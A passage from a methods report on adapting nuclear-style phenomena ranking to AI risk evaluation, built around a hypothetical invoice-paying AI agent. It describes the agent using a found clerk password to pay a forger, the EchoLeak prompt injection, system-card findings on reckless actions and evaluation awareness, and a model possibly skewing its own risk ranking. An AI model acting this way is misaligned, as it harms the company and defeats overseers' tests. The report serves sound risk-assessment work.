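- A **supposed internal cause** is an explanation of the behavior. For example, training may have taught the model to pursue a proxy goal, clearing the queue of invoices, in place of the intended goal of paying them correctly.
- A **condition** is a circumstance that makes the behavior more or less likely, such as a long context, meaning a large amount of text that the model processes at once.

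Suppose the invoice system comes across a clerk's password in the mailbox. Late in the day, with hundreds of invoices in its context, it receives a forged invoice with new bank details. It uses the password to enter these details in the supplier's record, then pays the forger. Suppose also that 4 of every 10 wrongful payments happen this way and the other 6 come from misread account numbers.

If the capability, the behavior, the cause and the condition each have a row, panelists will credit each row with the same 4 payments. Together with the 6 from misread numbers, the rows then add up to 22 payments, when there were only 10. Each figure could still be correct, since removing any one of the four might have prevented the payments. But because the table has four rows about passwords and one about misreading, a team that divided its testing time equally among the rows would spend most of it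 on passwords, although misreading causes more of the wrongful payments.

The panel can avoid this by giving each behavior its own row and recording the capability, condition and supposed cause in that row. However, a capability needs its own row if the figure of merit is the added success of a malicious user, because the user already has the intention and needs only the skill from the model. A condition needs its own row if it affects many behaviors and somebody can change it. For example, the company might clear the system's memory after every hundred invoices.

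Supposed causes should rarely get their own row in the list, because several may explain the same behavior. For example, in 2025 researchers reported EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An email with hidden instructions could lead Copilot to reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues could not determine from the public record whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from a user's requests, or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway. A panel could rank the behavior without knowing which explanation is correct, and note both because they may call for different remedies.

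### How independent the entries can be

Fichot and colleagues made it a principle that the processes and parameters in their table should be independent of one another. In a simulation, an analyst can change one parameter, hold the others fixed and see how much the result changes. The team estimated impacts from earlier studies of this kind and avoided expert judgment as much as possible.

Reactor phenomena do not always meet this standard. The Fukushima table has one entry for changes in core pressure, with boiling among the causes, and another for boiling caused by a fall in pressure.

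Changing a model's training to correct one behavior may shift others, because they all come from the same trained network. Ezell and colleagues cite an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI suggested that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have caused the problem in combination. Testers outside the company can seldom reduce one behavior without affecting the rest.

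A panel can still remove the overlaps that would distort its votes. It can ask whether an observer could record either of two behaviors without the other. "Uses a clerk's password without permission" and "exceeds its permissions" fail this test, because every case of unauthorized password use also exceeds the system's permissions. The panel should merge them or narrow the broader one. It keeps misread account numbers and false notes in memory as separate entries, because each can occur alone. It also records the link between them, since a misreading may sometimes produce a false note.

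Features of the surroundings come closest to being independent, because the company can lower the payment limit or have a second clerk read the log without changing anything else.

Wisakanto and colleagues let their hazard categories overlap to reduce the chance of missing something. Overlap makes sense during the search, but the panel should merge duplicates before it votes, because they would do the most damage during voting.

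### A template for each entry

In the Fukushima table, each phenomenon has a name and a short description. That may be enough for engineers who agree on what boiling is, but people agree less on what terms such as "reckless" and "deceptive" mean for AI. An entry for an AI phenomenon could have six fields: name, observable definition, conditions, path to the figure of merit, known evidence, and overlaps.

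Some evidence on unauthorized use of passwords comes from the developers of leading models. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in tests in realistic browsing and office environments, GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to take harmful actions such as unauthorized transactions, excessive access or circumvention of controls. Anthropic acknowledges in its June 2026 system card, the safety document it publishes with a new model, that Claude Mythos 5 still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions.

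| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Name | Uses credentials without permission |
| Observable definition | The system logs in, or tries to, with a password or key that neither its instructions nor a clerk has authorized for the task |
| Conditions | Credentials within reach in the mailbox; a rule that blocks the payment; possibly a long context |
| Path to the figure of merit | The system logs in as a clerk, changes a supplier's bank details and pays the wrong account |
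| Known evidence | OpenAI reports improvement on related behaviors; Anthropic reports that some reckless actions remain; neither result concerns this invoice system |
| Overlaps | Includes password cases of "exceeds its permissions"; hidden instructions in an invoice may trigger it |

An observer can apply this definition using login records, without knowing why the system acted. If nobody can describe a plausible path from the phenomenon to a wrongful payment or a slower recovery, the panel can leave it off the list.

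### Methods that can feed the list

Panelists left to themselves will tend to list what they have worked on or recently read about. Several existing methods can widen the search.

Past incidents are a good place to begin because they are hard to dismiss as far-fetched. Ezell and colleagues sort their causes into three groups. System factors include training data, instructions and scaffolding, and contextual factors include the task, tools and information. The third group, cognitive errors, covers observable failures to notice, understand, decide or act, and the term does not imply a humanlike mind. Their appendix lists 46 causes that a panel could use as a checklist, including mundane but common ones such as limits on how often an agent may use a tool.

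Incident analysis misses anything that has not happened yet. Its records also lack detail, because public databases rely on news articles and voluntary reports and usually don't include the agent's activity logs. Ezell and colleagues mention two crashes of one autonomous vehicle. Unexpected braking led to one and a misidentified stop sign led to the other, but a coarse classification might treat them as the same kind of event. The invoice company's own logs and records of near misses would probably be more useful than any public database.

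Wisakanto and colleagues look for unprecedented harms by starting from a taxonomy with four main categories. Three cover possible sources of harm: the system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, and its affordances, which are the inputs and surroundings that let it act. The fourth covers the areas of life where harm occurs. Assessors take one aspect at a time, imagine it at its highest plausible level with the others unchanged, and ask what new harm becomes possible. They then trace pathways from source to harm, and from harm back to source, partly to check whether the first search missed anything.

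The backward search works well for invoices. If money reaches the wrong account, the payment order contained a wrong number. That number came from the invoice, the supplier records or the system's memory, or it changed on the way. A list that includes nothing for one of these causes has a gap. The taxonomy helps less with such details because it favors breadth over depth, and its individual hazards are meant as illustrations. A panel for one company would also discard its many categories that concern harm to society.

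Hazards can also arise when every part works as intended. Analysts use system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to look for these hazards by treating safety as a control problem. They name the losses they want to prevent, then diagram who controls what and what feedback each controller receives. For each control action, they ask what happens if it is absent, wrong or badly timed. Rismani and colleagues applied STPA to three AI systems, including one that predicts blood poisoning in premature infants, and found that the method needed only a few adaptations.

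Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA and two related methods to an AI coding agent inside a generic frontier AI company, which they reconstructed from public documents. The methods led them to different findings:

- With STPA, they identified a command to stop the agent that arrives after the damage, because the warning or the decision took too long.
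- A method for early designs (STECA) revealed that the published plans name someone who may expand the agent's deployment but nobody who may reduce it.
- A method for studying everyday variation (FRAM) suggested that human reviewers who read the agent's explanation along with its code will tend to confirm the explanation and not judge the code independently.

The last of these would give the invoice panel a new entry, since the clerk also reads the system's reasons for each payment. Carlucci and colleagues did not confirm that the hazards occur in practice, and they expect other analysts to produce different lists from the same documents. FRAM also assumes that nobody is deliberately working against the controls. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) offers AI-specific prompts for finding causes with STPA, but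 it does not yet fully cover systems with several AI agents, so the panel would need another source for that row of its grid.

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) is simpler. Engineers go through a process step by step, list how each step could fail, and multiply ratings for severity, frequency and ease of detection. In *Introducing The ML FMEA*, Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues apply it to eleven steps of developing a machine-learning model. At the data-collection step, for instance, a delay can leave the model with outdated training data. The analysis helps developers find faults that start long before anyone uses the model. But the invoice company controls few of those steps, and the analysis gives it little information about how the finished system will behave with clerks and fraudsters. Carlucci and colleagues decided against FMEA because it catalogs the failures of individual components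 and is less suited to finding harm caused by their interaction.

Developers' system cards and risk reports are the most likely source of measurements on the exact model in the scenario. Anthropic's April 2026 card on Claude Mythos Preview drew on reports from pilot users, automated monitoring, a review of training, an automated behavior audit, and tests by outsiders. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the card, the model failed one test for destructive actions 0.8% of the time, compared with 25.0% for the older Claude Opus 4.5. Cards can exceed 200 pages, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, so someone should extract the relevant behaviors before the panel meets.

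A card covers only what the developer chose to test, usually in settings unlike the company's own. A low rate of a behavior is also a poor reason to remove it from the list. GPT-6 Astra, for example, showed higher rates of evaluation awareness, meaning that it more often believed, rightly or wrongly, that it was being tested. The testing organization Apollo, quoted in Transformer, concluded that low rates of misbehavior were therefore not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

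### Checking for gaps

The panel can estimate how much its list is missing, though it cannot prove that the list is complete. A second group can draw up its own list without seeing the first, as the three panels did for the Savannah River reactor, and the panel can then count the entries that only one group found.

Suppose group A lists 40 phenomena for the invoice system, group B lists 30, and 24 appear on both lists. Group B found 24 of A's 40, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the phenomena, its 30 entries imply a total of about 50. The combined lists contain 46, so about four are missing. If only 12 entries had matched, the same calculation would give a total of 100, with 42 missing. Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations from animals they catch, mark and catch again.

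The calculation assumes that the groups search independently and that every phenomenon is equally easy to find. But both groups will find the obvious ones, so the number missing is probably higher than the estimate. Choosing groups with different experience, such as security testers and accounts clerks, reduces this bias, while letting both groups ask the same AI model for ideas increases it. Carlucci and colleagues, who used language models to suggest scenarios, caution that this can skew which scenarios analysts consider.

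Someone also has to decide which entries on the two lists match. "Hidden instructions" on one list and "malicious invoice text" on the other may be the same phenomenon, and counting them as different would inflate the estimate. The observable definitions in the template make matches easier to judge.

As another check, the panel can set aside a dozen real incidents before it starts, then try to place each one in the finished list. If an incident fits nowhere, the list is missing an entry. If it fits only under a heading as broad as "makes a mistake", the panel should probably divide that heading. Neither check will reveal a behavior that first appears in a later model.

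When only one group has listed a phenomenon, the facilitator should ask the other group whether it overlooked the phenomenon or considered it implausible. If the group overlooked it, the panel should search that part of the system again. If the groups disagree about plausibility, the phenomenon can stay on the list until the panel ranks its importance.

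## Choosing the panel and collecting its judgments

The panel needs to understand the model, its surrounding software, its users and the bank, because the list covers all of them. For the invoice system, this requires five kinds of knowledge.

| Knowledge | A question it helps to answer | Who is likely to have it |
|---|---|---|
| How developers train models | Could training have rewarded the system for guessing an unreadable digit? | Researchers who have trained large models |
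| How evaluators test them | Did earlier tests of false log entries resemble this job? | Staff of testing organizations |
| How companies deploy them | Can the system reach passwords in the mailbox? | Engineers who run AI agents in businesses |
| Where the harm occurs | How do fraudsters fake invoices, and when can a bank recall money? | Fraud investigators, accounts clerks |
| Measurement | Do three errors in 400 invoices show a real change? | Statisticians |

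Few people have more than two of these. Developers keep many details of training secret, so most people who know those details have worked at a developer. Fraud investigators learn from years of cases, few of which have involved an AI system. Participants at the workshop that Jackson and colleagues held thought that people with both deep domain knowledge and enough understanding of AI were especially rare.

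An expert can also know the right field at the wrong level of detail. *Eliciting and Analyzing Expert Judgment*, Meyer and Booker's guide for the NRC, points out that a specialist in types of reactor may not know how likely a particular pipe is to break. Similarly, someone who studies deception in AI models may not know how often the model being evaluated misreads a scanned invoice.

Meyer and Booker also separate substantive expertise, which is knowledge of the subject, from normative expertise, which is skill in giving answers in a particular form, such as a probability or a rank. They suggest that a lack of normative expertise may explain why experts' judgments are often little better than laypeople's. A fraud investigator who has never used a ranking scale needs practice with it before her votes are very informative.

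The recommended size for a face-to-face meeting is five to nine experts per facilitator. A smaller group offers too little variety, and in a larger one the facilitator can't draw out each person's thinking or keep the group from following a leader. The fire panel had seven members. A seven-member panel for the invoice system could have one person for each row of the table, plus a second person each for deployment and the domain of harm, because most entries on the system's list concern things outside the model.

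The usual way to find experts is to ask known experts for names, but people tend to name those who agree with them. The sponsor can correct for this by setting quotas for employers and points of view. Meyer and Booker recommend a balanced group, partly to avoid criticism, although they did not find in their own studies that affiliation explained much of the difference between experts' answers. That finding may not hold for people who would lose money if a release were late, because affiliation is a weaker tie than a financial stake.

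### Insiders and outsiders

A developer's staff know about unpublished test results, abandoned training runs and faults that came back after a fix. Without that information, a panel might give a behavior a low knowledge rank when the developer has already measured it thoroughly, and the evaluation team would spend weeks repeating the work. But if staff vote, people whose pay depends on the release help decide which dangers get tested. Staff may be biased in either direction. A product manager may want a behavior ranked low to avoid delay, while a safety researcher may want her own topic ranked high.

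Outsiders depend on the same companies for much of what they know. A 2026 survey of 111 national security experts by the Institute for Security and Technology, a research organization, found that the US government cannot verify what frontier developers say about their models, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Respondents also worried that the industry could capture a government that relies on its expertise. Independent testers may also hope for more contracts from the developers they test. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop thought that an organization that provides services to a developer should not later audit it.

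The best compromise is probably to take evidence from insiders but not votes. The Fukushima exercise did it differently, with the manufacturers' engineers ranking first and outsiders reviewing their work. But those engineers were trying to improve a simulation of an accident that had already happened, so they had less to gain from a low rank than a developer does shortly before a release. Four arrangements would make the compromise workable:

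- **Disclosed interests.** Panelists list their recent employers, clients, grants and shareholdings, and the sponsor publishes the list with the votes. Readers can then check whether people with a stake voted differently from the rest.
- **A confidential evidence pack.** Panelists read the developer's unpublished results under a secrecy agreement. The public table gives ranks and reasons but omits details that would help an attacker or a competitor.
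- **Non-voting company witnesses.** The people who trained and tested the model answer the panel's questions and leave before the discussion. The facilitator records every question they decline to answer.
- **A neutral facilitator.** This person doesn't vote, has no ties to the developer, and receives the same fee whatever the result.

The exercise needs a plan for handling confidential information. Meyer and Booker found commercial secrets harder to handle than classified ones, because classified data has clear rules and companies fear that their data will reach competitors. Workshop participants favored publishing general findings and sharing sensitive details only with trusted technical bodies. They also suggested legal protection for companies that disclose a risk before they have a remedy.

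A developer can still choose flattering evidence for the pack. The panel can ask for a list of every test the developer ran on a behavior, including the ones it left out. If the developer refuses, the panel should rank the behavior on the evidence it has seen and note the refusal beside the rank.

People other than developers also have interests. The clerk at the invoice company may lose part of her job if the system can pay suppliers by itself, and the manager who bought the system wants it to succeed. The clerk also knows better than anyone how closely people read the log, so she would make a good witness, but an accounts clerk from another company could have the vote.

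### From the first vote to recorded dissent

In the Delphi method, which the RAND research institute developed in the 1950s, experts answer privately, read an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then answer again. Anonymity keeps a famous panelist from swaying the rest. Murray and colleagues used a variant called the IDEA protocol, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", in which the experts also talk to one another. They investigate the question, make private estimates, discuss the differences, and estimate again. The organizers then combine the second set of estimates.

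Each expert gives four numbers for every quantity: a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between them. This format is meant to reduce overconfidence. In the cyberattack work, one question might be how likely a criminal group is to develop a certain kind of malware with help from an AI model that can solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty. The experts answered such questions for about five difficulty levels.

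Murray and colleagues also gave the experts forecasting advice, practice exercises, and discussions in which superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, questioned them about their reasoning. The experts made both rounds of estimates remotely, but one risk model could still take an expert up to a month of part-time work.

They also tested whether a reviewer was checking the numbers. Before sending a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, they falsified three of them, along with the reasons given for those three. The expert objected to all three. The test covered only one reviewer, but a facilitator could easily repeat it by planting a few false statements in a draft table.

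A ranking exercise asks less of its panelists because they choose ranks rather than probabilities. It can still borrow the range. A vote of "medium, possibly high" tells the sponsor more than "medium", since new evidence might turn the phenomenon into a priority. The whole sequence could run like this:

1. **Evidence pack.** Two weeks before the meeting, panelists receive the decision statement, the scenario, the figure of merit, the list of phenomena and the evidence on each. They can propose changes to the list.
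2. **Training on the scales.** The panel ranks a few phenomena from a different system and compares answers, to find out whether "high" means the same thing to everyone.
3. **Private first vote.** Panelists rank every phenomenon alone and write a sentence or two of reasons for each rank.
4. **Discussion of the widest splits.** The facilitator starts with the phenomena on which votes differ most and asks people at both ends to explain.
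5. **Private second vote.** Panelists vote again and give a reason for any change.
6. **Recorded dissent.** The table shows both votes and the reasons of anyone who still disagrees.

The first step matters because, as Meyer and Booker warn, experts who are not given an assumption will supply their own and may end up answering different questions. They also describe a reactor study in which a separate panel had chosen the questions and the response scale. The experts were free to change both but felt they had no time, and several later said they did not want to defend the study.

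The fourth step saves the most time. Meyer and Booker estimate that a group needs 5 to 10 minutes for each answer with a few sentences of reasons. At that rate, discussing the importance of 40 phenomena would take three to seven hours. Discussing only the twelve phenomena the panel disagrees on most would take one to two hours.

The table should keep the first votes because discussion can produce agreement without persuading anyone. In a later cyberattack study by the same group as Murray's, the experts' estimates moved closer together after they saw the panel average, but their written reasons seldom mentioned the average. A panelist who changes a vote from low to high should have to name the argument that persuaded them.

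### Two large surveys of AI experts

Two expert surveys come closest to a ranking exercise for AI. The larger is the Delphi study in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). In it, 272 experts from 37 countries rated 24 risks, such as fraud, loss of privacy and AI-enabled weapons, over three rounds between September and November 2025. In the second and third rounds, they saw the distribution of earlier answers and others' anonymous comments, and could revise their ratings. Of the 272 experts, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds.

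Except on a question about their overall concerns, experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people assessed each one. To rate a risk's severity over the next five years, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that governments and companies carry on as before, and once assuming practical, cost-effective safeguards.

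On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if nothing changes. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. With safeguards, five risks stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%.

The experts also used five-point scales to rate who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for dealing with it. Saeri and colleagues counted the experts as agreeing on a rating if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median and more than 60% were exactly on it. The experts agreed in 81% of cases where the median was "extremely vulnerable", but in only 14% where it was "moderately vulnerable". A ranking panel should expect similar disagreement about the middle ranks and leave time to discuss them.

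Unlike a PIRT, the study lists broad risks to society rather than phenomena in one specified system, and it has no ranking for knowledge. Its measure of harm also combines ten kinds of damage, and a catastrophe could mean either more than a million deaths or losses of more than $100 billion. A single hurricane can cause $100 billion in damage, so two experts who both answered 20% may have had very different events in mind. The five risks with the highest average severity scored between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5, too close together for their order to mean much.

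The wording of the question also changed the order. Overreliance on AI ranked twentieth of the 24 risks for severity, but eighth when the experts named the three risks that worried them most.

The other survey resembles a PIRT more closely because it used two separate ratings. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), conducted for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, asked researchers about 105 areas of research on AI reliability and security. Of the 515 people invited, 53 rated at least one area between December 2024 and March 2025, in a single round without discussion.

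Respondents rated importance by how strongly they agreed that solving an area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm (more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage). They rated tractability by whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. Both scales ran from 1 to 5. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score.

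Research on predicting which new abilities appear as models grow ranked first, with 5.00 for importance and 4.25 for tractability, multiplied for a score of 21.25. But only three people rated its importance. If one of them had answered 4 instead of 5, the score would have been 19.8 and the area would have ranked third. Another 29 areas had too few ratings to include. The results are more reliable for areas with many raters, such as detecting hidden capabilities, which ranked sixth with 16 raters.

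The survey ranks research fields without reference to any particular system or accident. Tractability is different from knowledge level, since a poorly understood problem may be easy or hard to study, and is closer to the feasibility column in the fire exercise. Multiplying importance by tractability also hides which rating is low. Controlling access to models scored 4.75 for importance and 2.75 for tractability, for a product of about 13. An area rated 3.6 on both scales would get nearly the same score, though a funder would probably treat the two areas very differently.

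Both surveys relied on volunteers, and people who worry about AI may be more willing to answer. Of the 43 IAPS respondents who gave details about themselves, 84% named machine learning or computer science as their main field. A sponsor choosing a panel of seven can invite a fraud investigator, but is unlikely to find one by surveying people who publish AI papers.

### How well AI experts judge

Nobody can yet score experts on how well they rank AI behaviors, but there is evidence on how well they forecast AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. In March 2025, Todd had himself extrapolated existing trends to estimate what models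 would be able to do by the end of 2026, and his estimates were also too low.

Forecasts for 2025 alone were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecast in a survey with the year's results. Forecasters expected 40% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, and the result was 40.7%. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, they expected 60% and the result was 72.6%. They did worst on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

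Experts and superforecasters also disagree about harm. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament on catastrophic risks with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, described in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023). Saeri and colleagues note that experts in such long-range studies often give much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do. They also report that forecasting tournaments have put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, far below their own panel's figures. The comparison can't show who is right because the definitions of catastrophe differ, and one tournament set the threshold at 800 million deaths.

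The record of capability forecasts is some reason to trust AI experts over generalists about what models will soon be able to do, but it is much weaker evidence that experts are better at ranking behaviors. Someone forecasting a benchmark score can extend a trend line and will learn the answer on a known date. A panelist ranking false notes in the invoice system's memory has no trend line and must judge how much the notes would matter in one company, with its particular clerks and spending cap. No later event will settle whether "high" was correct.

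The errors may also matter less for a ranking. A panel that underestimates how fast every capability will improve could still rank the phenomena in the right order. But the order would be wrong if the panel underestimated some phenomena more than others. Forecasters who were right about mathematics and wrong about hacking made that kind of error.

A sponsor can get some direct evidence of the panelists' judgment by asking them to predict the results of tests that are about to run. Before the meeting, each panelist might predict how many of 50 invoices with a smudged account number the system will pay without asking a clerk. If most of them say two and the system pays 30, the sponsor should be wary of the panel's ranks for related behaviors. A good prediction would be less informative, because one test covers only a small part of the list.

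### Language models as panelists

A human panel is slow and expensive, and language models are a possible substitute because they have become good forecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI agents had probably matched skilled humans on its benchmark (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a summer contest in which ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by a margin too small to be statistically significant. Adding more bots didn't help, and a team of all 274 did much worse than the team of ten.

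These contests mostly use questions that events will soon settle. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, considers it unclear how far success in them extends to other kinds of question, such as how one event would change the chances of another. Rating a phenomenon's importance is a judgment of that kind.

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, tested language models on a task closer to a panel's work. They gave a model five expert roles, such as malware analyst and compliance officer, and had it give an estimate with reasons in each role. In the full procedure, another copy of the model summarizes the answers anonymously, and the model then revises its answer in each role.

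In tests with known answers, the researchers hid one AI agent's success rate on a hacking benchmark and asked the panel to estimate it from the other agents' results. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the average error was between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points on three benchmarks, while taking the average of the other agents gave errors of 12 to 20 points. When the researchers removed the names of the agents and benchmarks, most of the accuracy disappeared. The panels therefore relied heavily on prior information about the agents, which would be a problem with a new model that nobody has written about.

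They also compared the models with human panels. In an earlier malware study by Murray's group, two human panels differed from each other by an average of 16.6 percentage points. GPT-5.1 differed from one of those panels by only 5 points, and Claude Opus 4.1 by 12.8. The models agreed less with people on distant or open-ended questions, such as how many criminals would attempt an attack or how far melting ice would raise the sea by 2300.

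One disagreement came from the wording of the question. It was about the amount paid by victims who do pay a ransom, but most of the roles included victims who pay nothing in their averages, so the models' estimates were too low. Lorenz and Fritz found this by reading the models' reasons, and rewording the question removed most of the gap. A sponsor could also use models this way to find ambiguous entries before the human panel meets.

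The five roles add less variety than they seem to. In the first round of a ransomware study, different roles played by the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points, while the same role played by different models differed by 4.8. After the roles had seen one another's arguments, the difference between roles shrank to 0.5 points and the difference between models to 4.4. Five roles played by one model are therefore closer to one panelist than to five, and their near-unanimity is not evidence that they are right. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by the first-round spread and by the disagreement between different models.

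Using language models to rank phenomena creates a further problem when the system under study is also a language model. Jackson and colleagues describe the danger as circular, since the estimator is built on the same technology as the system it assesses. A model that overlooks hidden instructions in invoices may also fail to see why they matter when it ranks them. A model trained to describe itself as careful might rank its own recklessness low. A more capable model might even recognize the ranking's purpose and try to influence it. The tests with hacking benchmarks would not reveal any of these biases, because the models had no stake in the answers.

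Using a model from another developer reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because developers train their models on similar data and by similar methods. A facilitator can also run the ranking twice on the same evidence, naming the model under study in one run and a rival in the other. If the ranks for reckless behavior fall when the model ranks itself, the sponsor has good reason to discard those ranks.

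Models should therefore not vote in a ranking exercise, at least for now. They can still check the evidence pack for contradictions, argue against the majority before the second vote, and produce a separate table of rankings for the human panel to see after its first vote. If the models rank a phenomenon high and every human ranks it low, the facilitator can add it to the list of splits to discuss.

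## Ranking importance and knowledge

Once the list is complete, the panel ranks each phenomenon for importance and for knowledge. The ranks are useful only if every panelist means the same thing by "high" and "low", so nuclear panels define these terms in writing before anyone votes.

### The fire panel's scales

The fire panel used four scales, which the NRC published along with the votes. In slightly simplified wording, they were:

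| Rank | Importance | Adequacy of models | Adequacy of data | Feasibility of getting new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Has a first-order effect on the figure of merit | At least one mature model covers the full range of conditions | Detailed data are readily available, or existing knowledge allows a very reliable assessment | Existing experimental methods can supply the data |
| Medium | Has a secondary effect | Research has produced a candidate model that roughly fits some of the conditions | Data exist but are old, only moderately detailed or of doubtful accuracy | Existing methods would need moderate extension |
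| Low | Has a negligible effect, so a fire model can leave it out | Nobody has done significant research, and the form of a model is unknown or speculative | Data are coarse or missing, and even a moderately reliable assessment is impossible | Researchers would have to develop major new methods |
| Uncertain | May be important; needs exploratory experiments or a sensitivity study, then a new rank | The panel does not know what existing models can do | Not offered | Not offered |

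The panel applied the data scale separately to the input data that modelers feed into a simulation and the validation data they use to check its results. It also rated feasibility for each kind of data, so a phenomenon could have five ratings for knowledge. For airflow through the burning cabinet, the panel rated the models medium, the input data high and the validation data low, and expected new validation data to be easy to get. A single rating of "medium" would not have shown that the next step was to run validation tests.

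"Uncertain" is a separate answer because it calls for different work, either an exploratory experiment or a sensitivity study in which analysts vary one input at a time. Panelists vote "medium" when they have concluded that the phenomenon has a secondary effect, and "uncertain" when they have reached no conclusion and think the effect could be large. The NRC therefore gave uncertain phenomena their own category, Level 3, when it sorted the results. Level 1 held the priority phenomena, Level 2 held those that ranked high in importance and medium in knowledge, or medium in importance and low in knowledge, and Level 4 held everything else.

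On the knowledge scale, "low" means that the research does not exist, while "uncertain" means that the panel doesn't know whether it exists. A literature search or a question to the developer may settle an uncertain rating in an afternoon. The fire panel also answered "uncertain" when rating how feasible it would be to get data on manual firefighting in the switchgear room, although that scale did not offer the option. According to the NRC, the panel decided that human reliability was outside its expertise.

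Individual panelists also need a way to abstain. In an earlier NRC exercise on heavily used fuel, the panel had more than 20 members, who voted only on phenomena they had a firm opinion about. On the invoice panel, a fraud investigator who has never worked with the surrounding software would abstain on whether it drops digits. A software engineer who has studied that software but still can't tell how much the dropped digits matter would vote "uncertain".

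An AI panel can keep the four importance ranks, but panelists may interpret "first-order" and "secondary" differently. For the invoice system, the sponsor could rank a phenomenon high if removing or changing it would alter the number of wrongful payments by at least 25%, medium if by 5% to 25%, and low if by less than 5%. These thresholds are arbitrary, and panelists will usually have to estimate the percentages. The sponsor should still set the thresholds before the vote. Otherwise, two people who expect the same 10% change may choose different ranks.

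### Four questions about knowledge

The fire panel could ask how adequate fire models were because engineers simulate fires with equations. Nobody has a comparable simulation that predicts how an AI model will behave, so an AI panel needs different questions.

The fuel panel used a simpler scale. It called a phenomenon "known" if engineers had about 75–100% of full knowledge of it, "partially known" at 25–75%, and "unknown" below that. Such a scale makes voting quick, but panelists have no way to tell what full knowledge of an AI behavior would be. Four narrower questions, each with a description of a high and a low answer, would give them something to check:

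| Question | High | Low |
|---|---|---|
| Is the behavior well defined? | Two observers with the same logs nearly always agree on whether it occurred | Observers use different meanings or have to guess the system's motives |
| Can testers measure it repeatably? | A second team following the same instructions gets the same rate, within the margin expected by chance | The rate changes several-fold with small changes in wording or scoring |
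| Does anyone understand its cause? | Researchers have predicted which changes raise or lower the rate, and tests have confirmed the predictions | Several explanations fit, and no test has separated them |
| Do test results predict deployment? | Rates in earlier tests matched the rates in logs of real work under similar conditions | Nobody has compared them, or they did not match |

A medium answer means the evidence covers only part of the scenario. For example, testers may have compared test results with real work for printed invoices but not for scanned ones. "Uncertain" again means the panel doesn't know what evidence exists. This answer will be common when a developer keeps its results private.

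The questions are separate because a behavior can rate well on one and badly on another. Suppose a scoring program counts every login with a clerk's password as unauthorized, including logins the clerk approved. It may give the same rate every time, so the measurement looks repeatable, but its definition of an unauthorized login is wrong. Or suppose testers precisely measure how often account numbers are misread on clean, typed invoices, while suppliers send phone photos of crumpled ones. The definition and the measurement are both good, but the result is weak evidence of how often misreadings will happen in deployment.

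The panel also needs one overall knowledge level to identify the priority phenomena. A cautious rule is to take the lowest of the ratings for definition, measurement and prediction, since a failure in any of these makes the test result unreliable. The rating for cause should be left out. Researchers can seldom explain a trained model's behavior in enough detail for a high rating, so including it would rank nearly every behavior low. A company can also manage a behavior it can't explain, if it can measure how often the behavior occurs and that rate holds in real work. The rating for cause becomes useful when something changes, because someone who knows why the system misreads numbers can predict whether a new invoice format will make the problem worse.

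Under this rule, misread account numbers might be rated high for definition, high for measurement and medium for prediction, so the overall level would be medium. Unauthorized use of a password might be rated high, medium and uncertain, in which case the panel should ask the developer for evidence before settling on an overall level. The feasibility column can stay as it is.

### Importance, likelihood and severity

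Limited knowledge of a phenomenon can raise or lower the importance panelists give it. The fuel panel rated knowledge separately because earlier panels had tended to give high importance to whatever they did not fully understand. For the control-room fire, one panelist ranked the spread of fire inside the cabinet low partly because it was hard to characterize. A process's effect on the outcome does not depend on how well people can describe it, so a facilitator who hears either argument should ask for the vote again.

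Likelihood and severity are harder to separate from importance. Likelihood is how often a phenomenon occurs, and severity is how much harm one occurrence does. Importance depends on likelihood and sometimes severity, but differs from both.

Suppose that, in every 10,000 invoices, 100 have a smudged account number and the system misreads two of those, while four contain hidden instructions and two of those succeed. Each problem causes two wrongful payments, so they are equally important if the figure of merit is the number of wrongful payments. If the frauds cost $4,900 each and the misreadings $200 each, some panelists will want to rank the frauds higher, but they would then be voting on a different figure of merit. If the finance director agrees with them, she should change the figure of merit to dollars lost, and the panel should vote again.

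The two problems also need different tests, though they are equally important. Testers can photocopy a few thousand smudged invoices and count the errors. For the frauds, they have to write attacks themselves and separately estimate how often real fraudsters would try them. A table that records only a combined score would not show this difference.

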